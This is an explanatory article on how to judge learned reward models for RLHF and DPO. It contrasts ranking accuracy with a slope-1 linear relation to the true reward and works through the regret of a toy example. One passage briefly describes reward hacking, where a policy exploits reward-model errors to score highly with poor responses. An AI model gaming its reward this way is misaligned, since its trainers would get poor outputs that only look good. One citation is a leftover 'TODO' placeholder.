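# Evaluating learned reward models for offline RLHF beyond ranking accuracy

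## Reward models, the RLHF objective and offline optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which responses are better. Developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a reward model whose scores agree with those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. The language model learns about human preferences only through that number, so developers want to know how good a reward model is before they train against it. Most look at ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Whether ranking accuracy is a sensible test depends on how training uses the scores.

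### Prompts, responses and policies

A user gives a language model a text prompt, x, and the model produces a response, y, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and this literature treats a language model as a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to define an action for text. Either each token is an action, or the whole response is one action with one reward. The second is simpler because it drops the token-by-token dynamics.

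People find it hard to give consistent numerical grades, so labellers usually compare responses instead. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The theory assumes that these choices reflect a true reward. Nobody observes this reward in practice, so researchers who need one for an experiment choose a substitute. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier's output as the true reward, which let them both generate the preference pairs and grade the finished policy with it.

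As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To get from comparisons to numbers one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. In the original form, as *TODO* (2024) sets it out, each competitor has a positive strength λ, and the first beats the second with probability λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂). For responses, the strength is the exponential of the reward:

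P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. In the toy case, labellers choose *a* over *b* about 73% of the time (a difference of 1), *a* over *c* about 88% and *a* over *d* about 95%. The response with the higher reward wins more often, by a margin that grows with the difference in rewards.

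The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of a reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known under-specification of the model. Practitioners often fix the level by convention, shifting the learned rewards so that they average zero over the dataset.

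The logistic curve is a modelling choice. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) contrasts it with the older Thurstone model, which assumes Gaussian noise in people's judgments. Under that model, the same choice frequencies would imply somewhat different reward gaps. A more serious worry is that preferences may be cyclic, with *a* preferred to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, count this among the cases that a Bradley-Terry reward model handles badly, and no assignment of one number to each response can reproduce a cycle. Where preferences are cyclic, there is no true reward to recover, so it makes little sense to ask how close a learned reward comes to it.

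Granted the assumption, fitting a reward model is an ordinary classification problem. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labellers' choices, averaged over the pairs in the dataset:

L(r) = − average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 2, 0.69 for a tie, and 1.31 for a pair in the wrong order by 1. So the loss depends on the gaps, whereas ranking accuracy depends only on their signs. If a great many labellers compare *a* with *b* and 73% choose *a*, the loss on that pair is lowest when the learned gap is 1, which is the true gap. In principle, then, the data contain information about the size of the reward gap as well as the order.

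### The RLHF objective and the role of β

With a reward in hand, training looks for the policy π that maximises

expected reward of π's responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the RLHF objective. The reference policy π_ref is the language model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts probability towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

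The objective includes a KL penalty because the reward model is only an estimate. Its training pairs cover a small part of the possible responses, and some poor responses outside that part will get high scores. A policy that only maximises the score tends to find them, which is known as reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves some variety in the responses and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that the KL penalty is too lenient towards some policies, since reward hacking still happens with it, and too harsh towards some good policies that have moved far from the reference policy.

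The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence from the reference policy. In the toy case, a uniform reference policy gives each of the four responses a probability of 1/4. It earns an average reward of 1.5 with no divergence, so its value is 1.5 for any β. A policy that always answers *a* earns a reward of 3 with a divergence of log 4, or about 1.39. Its value is 2.86 when β = 0.1, 1.61 when β = 1 and −3.93 when β = 5, so it is much better than the reference policy at the lowest β, slightly better at the middle one and much worse at the highest. The best policy for a given β usually lies somewhere between these two. In their sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, a hundredfold range.

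The objective's first term is an average over responses generated by the policy, and because text is discrete, one cannot simply differentiate through the sampling. Practitioners therefore usually use a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the policy generates fresh responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts β times the log-ratio from each score and shifts the policy towards the responses with high adjusted scores.

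### Direct preference optimisation and the log-ratio reward

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and called it direct preference optimisation (DPO). For any given reward, the RLHF objective has a best policy with a known formula. They turned that formula round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

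L_DPO(π) = − average of log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

It has the same form as the loss above. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that training now adjusts the policy's parameters instead.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) the log-ratio reward in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*; other authors call it the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. With β = 1, a response whose probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5 has a log-ratio reward of 0.69, and one whose probability falls from 0.25 to 0.05 has a log-ratio reward of −1.61. Every policy, however it was trained, has a log-ratio reward relative to a given reference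 policy, and the policy is already optimal for that reward.

Developers usually build an explicit reward model by adding one linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and log-ratio reward models from the same six language models, which had between one and eight billion parameters. They used the same data and loss for both, so that only the calculation of the reward differed. The explicit reward models tended to rank responses more accurately, both on the original kind of test data and after the researchers had paraphrased or translated the responses. On mathematics and code, the log-ratio rewards did as well or better. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that a log-ratio reward depends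 heavily on the particular tokens in a response, so raising it for one wording may leave it unchanged for another wording of the same answer, or even lower it.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. The log-ratio reward distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on test data, slightly above the explicit reward model's 98.0%, yet the corresponding policy did not generate a single correct cycle. They prove that a log-ratio reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ while the total probability of a correct response grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). For a margin of 1 and β = 1, that factor is about 2.7, which is of little use if the reference policy almost never finds a correct answer.

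The two kinds of reward also differ in range. It is reasonable to assume that a reward network's output is bounded, as *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) does in its analysis of reinforcement learning methods. A log-ratio reward has no natural bound, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the policy's probability for a response approaches zero.

### What "offline" means

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, sort training methods by where the responces come from. Online methods such as PPO use new responses from the current policy, while offline methods use responses from a fixed source. DPO in its original form is offline because the pairs of responses exist before training starts, and training uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to them. Hong and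 colleagues describe DPO as converting the RLHF problem into an offline supervised task.

The DPO loss can also be used online. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss is applied with the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. This is meant to address drift in offline training, where the policy eventually generates text quite unlike the training pairs but the loss still measures only those pairs. Calandriello and colleagues warn that an offline method can produce a bad policy that has a low loss but favours responses outside the data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that DPO has no theoretical guarantee about how much a fall in the loss raises the expected reward.

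Confusingly, Xu and colleagues use "offline RLHF" in another sense, for a procedure that learns an explicit reward model from a fixed set of preferences and then optimises a policy against it, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling (drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score). Both methods generate new responses, and only the human labelling is offline. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise defines its offline setting as learning from data already collected, without further interaction with people. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) puts this procedure and DPO under one heading. For control tasks, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a version with no new sampling, in which a learned reward labels a static dataset of recorded behaviour and an offline reinforcement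 learning algorithm then learns a policy from it.

The distinction affects how a reward can be evaluated. A procedure like that of Xu and colleagues has a separate reward model, which a developer can test before training any policy and which will later have to score unlabelled responses. Offline optimisation in the narrower sense trains the policy on a fixed dataset with a supervised loss, without sampling. With DPO, the reward to evaluate is therefore the policy's own log-ratio reward, which is learned only as the policy trains.

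### Four candidate reward models

The toy case still has one prompt, four responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. To compare learned rewards with the true reward, each column after the true reward shows a reward model that a developer might have ended up with, using invented numbers.

| Response | True reward | Shifted | Doubled | Squashed | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
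| *b* | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2.9 | 2 |
| *c* | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| *d* | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Which of the four candidates is the best one to optimise a policy against?

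## Ranking accuracy and the argument that it is enough

The shifted, doubled and squashed reward models tie for first place in ranking accuracy, and the swapped one comes last. The first three rank *a* highest, then *b*, *c* and *d*, so they get all six pairs right. The swapped model scores *d* slightly above *c*, so it gets five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

### Definition

Write r for the true reward and r̂ for a learned one. On a test set of preference pairs, the ranking accuracy of r̂ is

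Acc(r̂) = share of pairs for which r̂(x, y⁺) > r̂(x, y⁻)

Ranking accuracy depends on the test set as well as the reward model. The swapped model scores 83% when each of the six pairs appears equally often. It would score 67% on a test set of only neighbours in the true order (*a* with *b*, *b* with *c*, *c* with *d*), and 100% if every pair included *a*.

Real reward models can swap ranks in the same way. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4 and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares reward models on responses they disagree about. In that comparison, the Gemma model agreed with the reference judge 91.6% of the time and the Qwen model only 37.6%. Scores below 50% are possible on such a test because it leaves out the pairs that every model gets right.

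Accuracy also depends on who decides which response is better. If a single labeller judged each of the six toy pairs, choosing with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the true reward would agree with only 82% of the labels on average, and the swapped model with 74%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some older preference test sets to between 60 and 70%. A score of 68% on one of these sets could therefore be close to the best attainable.

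The treatment of ties can also change how reward models rank. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score videos, reports results both with ties counted as wrong and with ties left out. Leaving them out moves one model from seventh place to second. Another model, LiFT, produced ties on 61% of the pairs.

Ranking accuracy became the standard measure for good practical reasons. It needs only preference labels, which developers already collect for training, whereas measuring the distance to the true reward requires knowing the true reward. It also takes little compute, because evaluators score each response once and train no policy. Since only the order of two scores matters, models whose scores run from 0 to 1 can share a leaderboard with models whose scores run from −40 to 40. Lambert and colleagues could also include DPO models by comparing the log-ratio rewards of the two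 responses, because the value of β does not affect which is larger.

### How benchmarks compute it

The original RewardBench applies the definition directly. Its four main sections cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and contain 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. To reduce the problem of annotator disagreement, Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in the rejected code or a wrong fact. Random scoring gets 50%, and the best open model in their first results scored 89.0.

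Scores like that leave little room to tell good reward models apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pair with four responses, one correct and three incorrect. A reward model gets the point only if it scores the correct response highest, so random scoring gets 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the best model in the paper got 84.1 overall but 66.3 on precise instruction following.

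The ties domain is the only one of the six in which the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores affects the benchmark result. Its prompts have several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the domain's result depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct ones. Malik and colleagues want training to push harder towards correctness than towards any one of several equally good answers.

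Other benchmarks use different comparisons. RM-Bench has three phrasings of each chosen response and three of each rejected one, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes testing all nine pairings. *RMGAP* (2026) reports both pairwise accuracy and the share of prompts on which the preferred response beats every alternative. The second measure is stricter because one mistake makes the whole prompt count as a failure. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, also tests whether the scores reproduce the entire ranking of three or four reports.

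The choice between these rules makes no difference to three of the toy candidates and a large difference to the fourth:

| Scoring rule | Shifted | Doubled | Squashed | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Best of the four on top | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole ranking correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

All three rules use only the order of the scores, so none of them can separate the squashed model from the shifted one.

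### The case for order alone

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that this is as it should be. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of a reward model is to find good responses. Developers have no separate use for accurate predictions of how often labellers will choose one response over another.
2. Passing all the rewards through a strictly increasing function may change those predictions, but the best response stays the best.
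3. A learned reward therefore needs only to put responses in the same order as the true reward.
4. Preference labels contain enough information to learn that order, even though labellers make mistakes, especially on close pairs.

The condition in the third step is order consistency. Formally, for any two distinct prompt-response pairs, the learned and true reward differences must have the same sign:

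(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) × (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0

This is equivalent to r̂ = h(r) for some strictly increasing function h. For the shifted model, h adds 5, and for the doubled model, it multiplies by 2. For the squashed model, h sends 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 2.8, 2.9 and 3, which is still increasing. No such function exists for the swapped model, because it would have to send 0 to 0.5 and 1 to 0.4.

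The condition also covers responses to different prompts, so it is stricter than the argument requires. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt may change the order across prompts, but not which response to that prompt scores highest.

The fourth step relies on a proof whose conditions may not hold. Sun and colleagues assume that a labeller's chance of choosing correctly is at least one half and rises with the true reward gap, an assumption that Bradley-Terry labellers satisfy. They prove that a reward model that agrees with nearly all the labels will also agree with most of the true order. But their proposition requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels, and even the true reward agrees with only 82% of the toy labeller's labels. The stronger form of the result also requires labellers who are right more than 90% of the time on almost every pair.

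Still, a simpler argument supports most of the claim that ranking accuracy is enough. If labellers are more often right than wrong on every pair, the true order has the highest expected agreement with their labels. In the toy case, expected agreement is 82% for the true order and 74% for the swapped order. With enough labels, the reward model with the highest accuracy will therefore be order-consistent, provided that the candidates include an order-consistent model and the test covers all the pairs that matter.

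### A classifier in place of Bradley-Terry

If only the order of responses matters, the Bradley-Terry loss may be solving a harder problem than necessary. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the longer version of the paper, makes this point by comparing accuracy with calibration. A classifier can correctly predict which response wins without giving the right probability, and the Bradley-Terry loss rewards both.

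Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. But a response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison, whereas chatbot leaderboards have compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times. The network therefore has to infer a response's reward from its similarity to other responses. The error bound for a reward gap also contains the factor 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability that one response beats the other. This factor grows with the gap, from about 5 for *a* against *b* to about 22 for *a* against *d*, so large gaps are the hardest to estimate.

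Their alternative turns each comparison into two training examples, with the chosen response labelled "win" and the rejected response labelled "loss". Any off-the-shelf classifier can then learn to predict the label from one prompt and one response, and its log-odds of a win serve as the reward. This reward estimates how often a response beats a random opponent, whereas Bradley-Terry estimates how often it beats a particular one.

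In the toy case, suppose labellers compare each response with the other three equally often. Then *a* wins 85% of its comparisons, *b* 63%, *c* 37% and *d* 15%, and the log-odds are 1.77, 0.52, −0.52 and −1.77. The order is right, but the gaps are 1.25, 1.04 and 1.25, while the true gaps are all 1. So even a perfect classifier with unlimited data does not recover the true reward up to a constant. The order also depends on which responses are compared. If labellers compared only *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, then *c* would win 73% of its comparisons and *b* only 27%, and the classifier would rank *c* above *b*.

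### The 12,000 experimental runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without supervised fine-tuning. They used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, which each have over 40,000 training prompts. Existing reward models stood in for the true reward and, with added noise, for the labellers. As assumed above, the simulated labellers made more mistakes on closer pairs, and their overall error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. The researchers varied the number of labelled pairs from 5,000 to 40,000.

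The researchers trained three reward models on these labels: a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees. All three used Gemma 2B embeddings of the text as input, so each run took less than half an hour on one processor core. The researchers did more than 12,000 runs, with five random seeds per setting. For each test prompt, the policy generated 500 responses, the learned reward model picked one, and the researchers recorded how much higher its true reward was than that of the base model's usual output.

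The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, and they stayed ahead at every dataset size in the main comparison. Sun and colleagues also had the simulated labellers compare responses to different prompts. This helped all three methods, most of all when the two responses to a single prompt were similar in quality, which made their labels nearly random.

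These results are useful evidence about which method learns a better order from noisy labels, but not about whether order is enough. In every run, passing the learned reward through any increasing function would have left the choice among the 500 responses unchanged, so the experiments could not have detected any harm from distorted gaps between rewards. Sun and colleagues chose this way of picking responses because it is stable and often performs better than PPO, and because fine-tuning a separate language model for each of 12,000 runs would have required far too much computation. Those are sensible reasons, but the resulting evaluation assumes the second step of the argument rather than testing it.

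### Where order is enough

Whether ranking responses correctly is enough depends on how a developer uses the reward. Sun and colleagues name sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits (problems in which a learner picks one action for each situation) as settings where the correct order is enough.

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, is the clearest example. If h is strictly increasing, the response with the highest r also has the highest h(r), so every order-consistent reward model gives the same selection. With the uniform toy policy and n = 4, selection returns *a* 68% of the time under the true reward and under the shifted, doubled and squashed models. The output moves further from the original policy as n grows, regardless of the size of the rewards. Accuracy should therefore predict success at best-of-n selection, and Malik and colleagues found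 a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models.

The order of the rewards is also enough to determine which policy maximises expected reward when there is no KL penalty. A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of its responses' rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest entry, so the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. All four candidates lead to a policy that always answers *a*, including the swapped one, which misorders only responses ranked below *a*.

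This only works because the best policy always gives one response. Under the true reward, a policy that always answers *c* has a value of 1, while one that answers *a* half the time and *d* half the time has a value of 1.5. Under the squashed reward, their values are 2.8 and 1.5, so the order of the policies reverses even though the squashed model ranks every pair of responses correctly. Without a KL penalty, the reversal does no harm if training reaches the optimum, since always answering *a* beats both policies. But the RLHF objective has a KL penalty, which usually makes the best policy a mixture, so the second step of the argument no longer follows.

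### Equal weight for unequal errors

Even where perfect order is enough, it does not follow that 90% accuracy is better than 80%. Ranking accuracy counts every wrong pair the same. Consider a reward model that swaps *a* and *b* instead of *c* and *d*. Its accuracy is also 83%. The table shows how often each model fails to select the best of n responses drawn from the uniform policy:

| Responses drawn | *c* and *d* swapped | *a* and *b* swapped |
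|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 43% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 98% |

With two draws, best-of-n compares one random pair, so the two models are equally good. With sixteen draws, one is almost perfect and the other is almost always wrong. Accuracy also doesn't depend on how much reward a mistake loses. If the true reward of *a* were 30 instead of 3, choosing *b* over it would lose 28 points instead of 1, and the accuracy of both models would still be 83%.

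Ranking accuracy also counts every correctly ordered pair equally, whatever the gap between the two scores. The squashed model gets full credit for placing *a* above *b* by 0.1 and *c* above *d* by 2.8, although both true gaps are 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its scores imply that labellers choose *a* over *b* about 52% of the time and *c* over *d* about 94% of the time. The actual figure is 73% for both. A developer could discover this by collecting enough labels, but ranking accuracy would still be 100%.

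## The linear relation that the RLHF objective requires

The KL penalty usually makes the best policy a mixture of responses, in proportions that depend on how far apart their rewards are. The exact formula for these proportions also shows what condition a learned reward has to meet, and how much value a policy loses when the reward doesn't meet it.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt x. A policy's value is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses it generates. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

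π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses to the prompt. The proof that no other policy does as well is short:

1. Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Substitute this into the value of an arbitrary policy π. The reference policy cancels, so the value of π is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).
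3. The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π\* is the unique best policy, with a value of β log Z(x).

Hong and colleagues give this argument in an appendix and credit it to Korbak and colleagues (2022) and Rafailov and colleagues, who in turn cite four earlier papers for the formula. Nobody evaluates Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. PPO and DPO avoid computing it.

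In the toy case, with rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the four exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives an optimal policy of (0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032) for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Its value is 2.05, compared with 1.5 for the reference policy and 1.61 for a policy that always answers *a*.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x) and leaves a rule about odds:

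log(π\*(y₁ | x) / π\*(y₂ | x)) = log(π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β

Training should therefore shift the log-odds between two responses by exactly their reward gap divided by β. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the same result as pooling two opinions. The optimal policy is proportional to a weighted geometric average of the reference policy, with weight 1, and a preference distribution, with weight 1/β. The preference distribution is exp(r) rescaled to sum to one, and it extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to the whole set of responses. The two distributions have equal weight at β = 1, and at β = 0.01 the preference distribution has a hundred times the weight of the reference policy.

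The reference policy still limits what training can do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with a reference probability of zero can never gain probability. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. If the reference policy is a million times less likely to give one response than another, the rarer response needs a reward advantage of 13.8β to become equally likely after training.

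### Slope-1 linearity

Rearranging the first step of the proof gives

β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The left side is the log-ratio reward of the optimal policy. The right side is the true reward minus a number that depends on the prompt alone. If one plots the log-ratio reward against the true reward for all responses to one prompt, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Hong and colleagues call this slope-1 linearity. For any learned reward r̂, the condition is

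r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) may differ between prompts but must be the same for every response to a given prompt.

So the optimal policy satisfies the condition. The converse also holds: if a policy's log-ratio reward satisfies it, the policy is optimal. To prove this, suppose that β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) + C(x). Exponentiating and comparing with the formula for π\* gives

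π(y | x) = π\*(y | x) × Z(x) exp(C(x) / β)

The factor multiplying π\* is the same for every response. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1 over the responses, so the factor must equal 1 and the two policies are identical.

This also determines the constant for a log-ratio reward, which must be −β log Z(x). In the toy case, the constant is −2.05, and the optimal policy's log-ratio rewards are 0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. No policy could have log-ratio rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, because three responses would become more likely and none would become less likely.

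An explicit reward model has no such restriction on its constant, but the condition on it is otherwise the same. Suppose that a developer optimises a policy perfectly against r̂. The policy's log-ratio reward then equals r̂ plus a constant for each prompt, so it matches the true reward up to such a constant only if r̂ does. Rafailov and colleagues state in a lemma about equivalence classes that two rewards have the same optimal policy if their difference depends only on the prompt. The converse follows from the formula, because two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ only by β times the difference between their values of log Z(x).

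A linear relation between a policy's log-ratio reward and the *learned* reward is much weaker evidence. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, plotted the shift in their policy's probabilities against the estimated rewards. They caution that the plot is a check only on the policy update, because the optimal policy for any reward model, even a poor one, would produce the expected pattern.

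The logarithm in the condition comes from the KL penalty. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes that existing theory mostly concerns this penalty, although some recent experiments use others. Latham and Moharrami give the optimal policy for a wider family of divergences. Pearson's divergence averages the squared difference between π/π_ref and 1 over the reference policy's responses. With this penalty, the ratio π/π_ref itself is a linear function of the reward, cut off at zero. The toy policy would become (0.438, 0.313, 0.188, 0.063), and each extra point of reward would add 0.5 to the ratio. So a log-ratio reward that fails the slope-1 test might come from a policy that is optimal for another penalty.

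### A constant for the prompt but not for the response

A policy's probabilities for the responses to each prompt sum to one. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z(x). The extra 5 also raises the value of every policy equally. A policy can't increase its value by favoring prompts with larger offsets, because users choose the prompts.

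An offset that depends on the response changes the policy's odds of giving one response over another. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for every word. A response that is 100 words longer than an equally good one then gets a reward that is higher by 1. With β = 1, this difference multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by e, or about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

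Preference pairs can't determine C(x), but training doesn't depend on it. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) remove the ambiguity by subtracting a fixed policy's average reward from the objective. They note that the choice of this fixed policy affects neither the optimal policy nor the regret.

The offset matters when the reward must meet an absolute standard. Latham and Moharrami study training in which the expected reward of a protected group must stay above a minimum. Adding b(x) to that group's reward leaves all its preferences unchanged but can make a failing policy pass. The minimum is therefore meaningful only if the developer has fixed the reward's zero point. Requiring the group's expected reward to exceed its value under the reference policy by some margin avoids the problem, because the offset cancels.

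### Regret

Regret is the gap between a policy's value and the best attainable value. The second step of the proof gives both, and subtracting one from the other leaves

regret of π = β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

We average this over all prompts. The divergence is from the learned policy to the optimal one, so it averages over the learned policy's responses.

The identity shows which toy reward model is best to optimise a policy against. The results in the table hold if training reaches the exact optimum for each learned reward. The last three columns use the true reward.

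| Reward used in training | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Expected reward | KL from reference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or shifted | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 2.49 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Doubled | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 2.84 | 0.93 | 0.140 |
| Squashed | 0.361 | 0.326 | 0.295 | 0.018 | 2.03 | 0.22 | 0.245 |
| Swapped | 0.656 | 0.241 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 2.50 | 0.46 | 0.016 |

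The shifted model has zero regret, as the condition implies. The swapped model comes second, although it is the only one of the four with a ranking error. The squashed model ranks every pair correctly but has fifteen times the regret of the swapped model. The reference policy without further training has a regret of 0.554, so using the squashed model loses 44% of the possible improvement over that policy, while using the swapped model loses 3%.

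The doubled model's policy earns a higher true reward than the optimal policy, but its KL divergence is more than twice as large. At β = 1, the extra 0.35 of reward doesn't offset the extra 0.49 of KL. Judged by reward alone, the doubled model would look like the best of the four. The squashed model scores response *c* only 0.2 below *a*, so its policy answers *c* 30% of the time instead of the optimal 9%.

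Ranking errors can still be harmful, even though the swapped model succeeds. Swapping the scores of *a* and *b* instead gives the same accuracy but a regret of 0.407, about 25 times as high.

Small departures from the condition cause little regret. Latham and Moharrami prove that if the learned reward is within ε of the true reward on every response, the regret is at most the smaller of 2ε and ε²/(2β), leaving aside the part of their result that concerns the protected group. Offsets don't affect the policy, so we can first subtract the constant that makes ε smallest. For the squashed model, ε is then 0.9 and the bound is 0.405, while the actual regret is 0.245. For the swapped model, the bound is 0.151 and the actual regret is 0.016, so the bound can be very loose.

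Because of the square, halving a small error cuts the bound to a quarter. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) use the same curvature to work out how much feedback training needs. Earlier analyses implied that cutting the regret to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many labels. Zhao and colleagues show that ten times as many can be enough once the regret is small, if the reference policy covers the possible responses well and the learner collects some of the labels during training.

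### Slopes other than 1

Some failures of the condition are easy to repair. If the learned reward is 2r + C(x) on every prompt, the developer can train with 2β instead of β. The formula depends on the reward only through r/β, so the factor of 2 cancels and the doubled model's regret falls from 0.140 to zero. Developers who try several values of β and keep the best policy may make this correction without knowing it.

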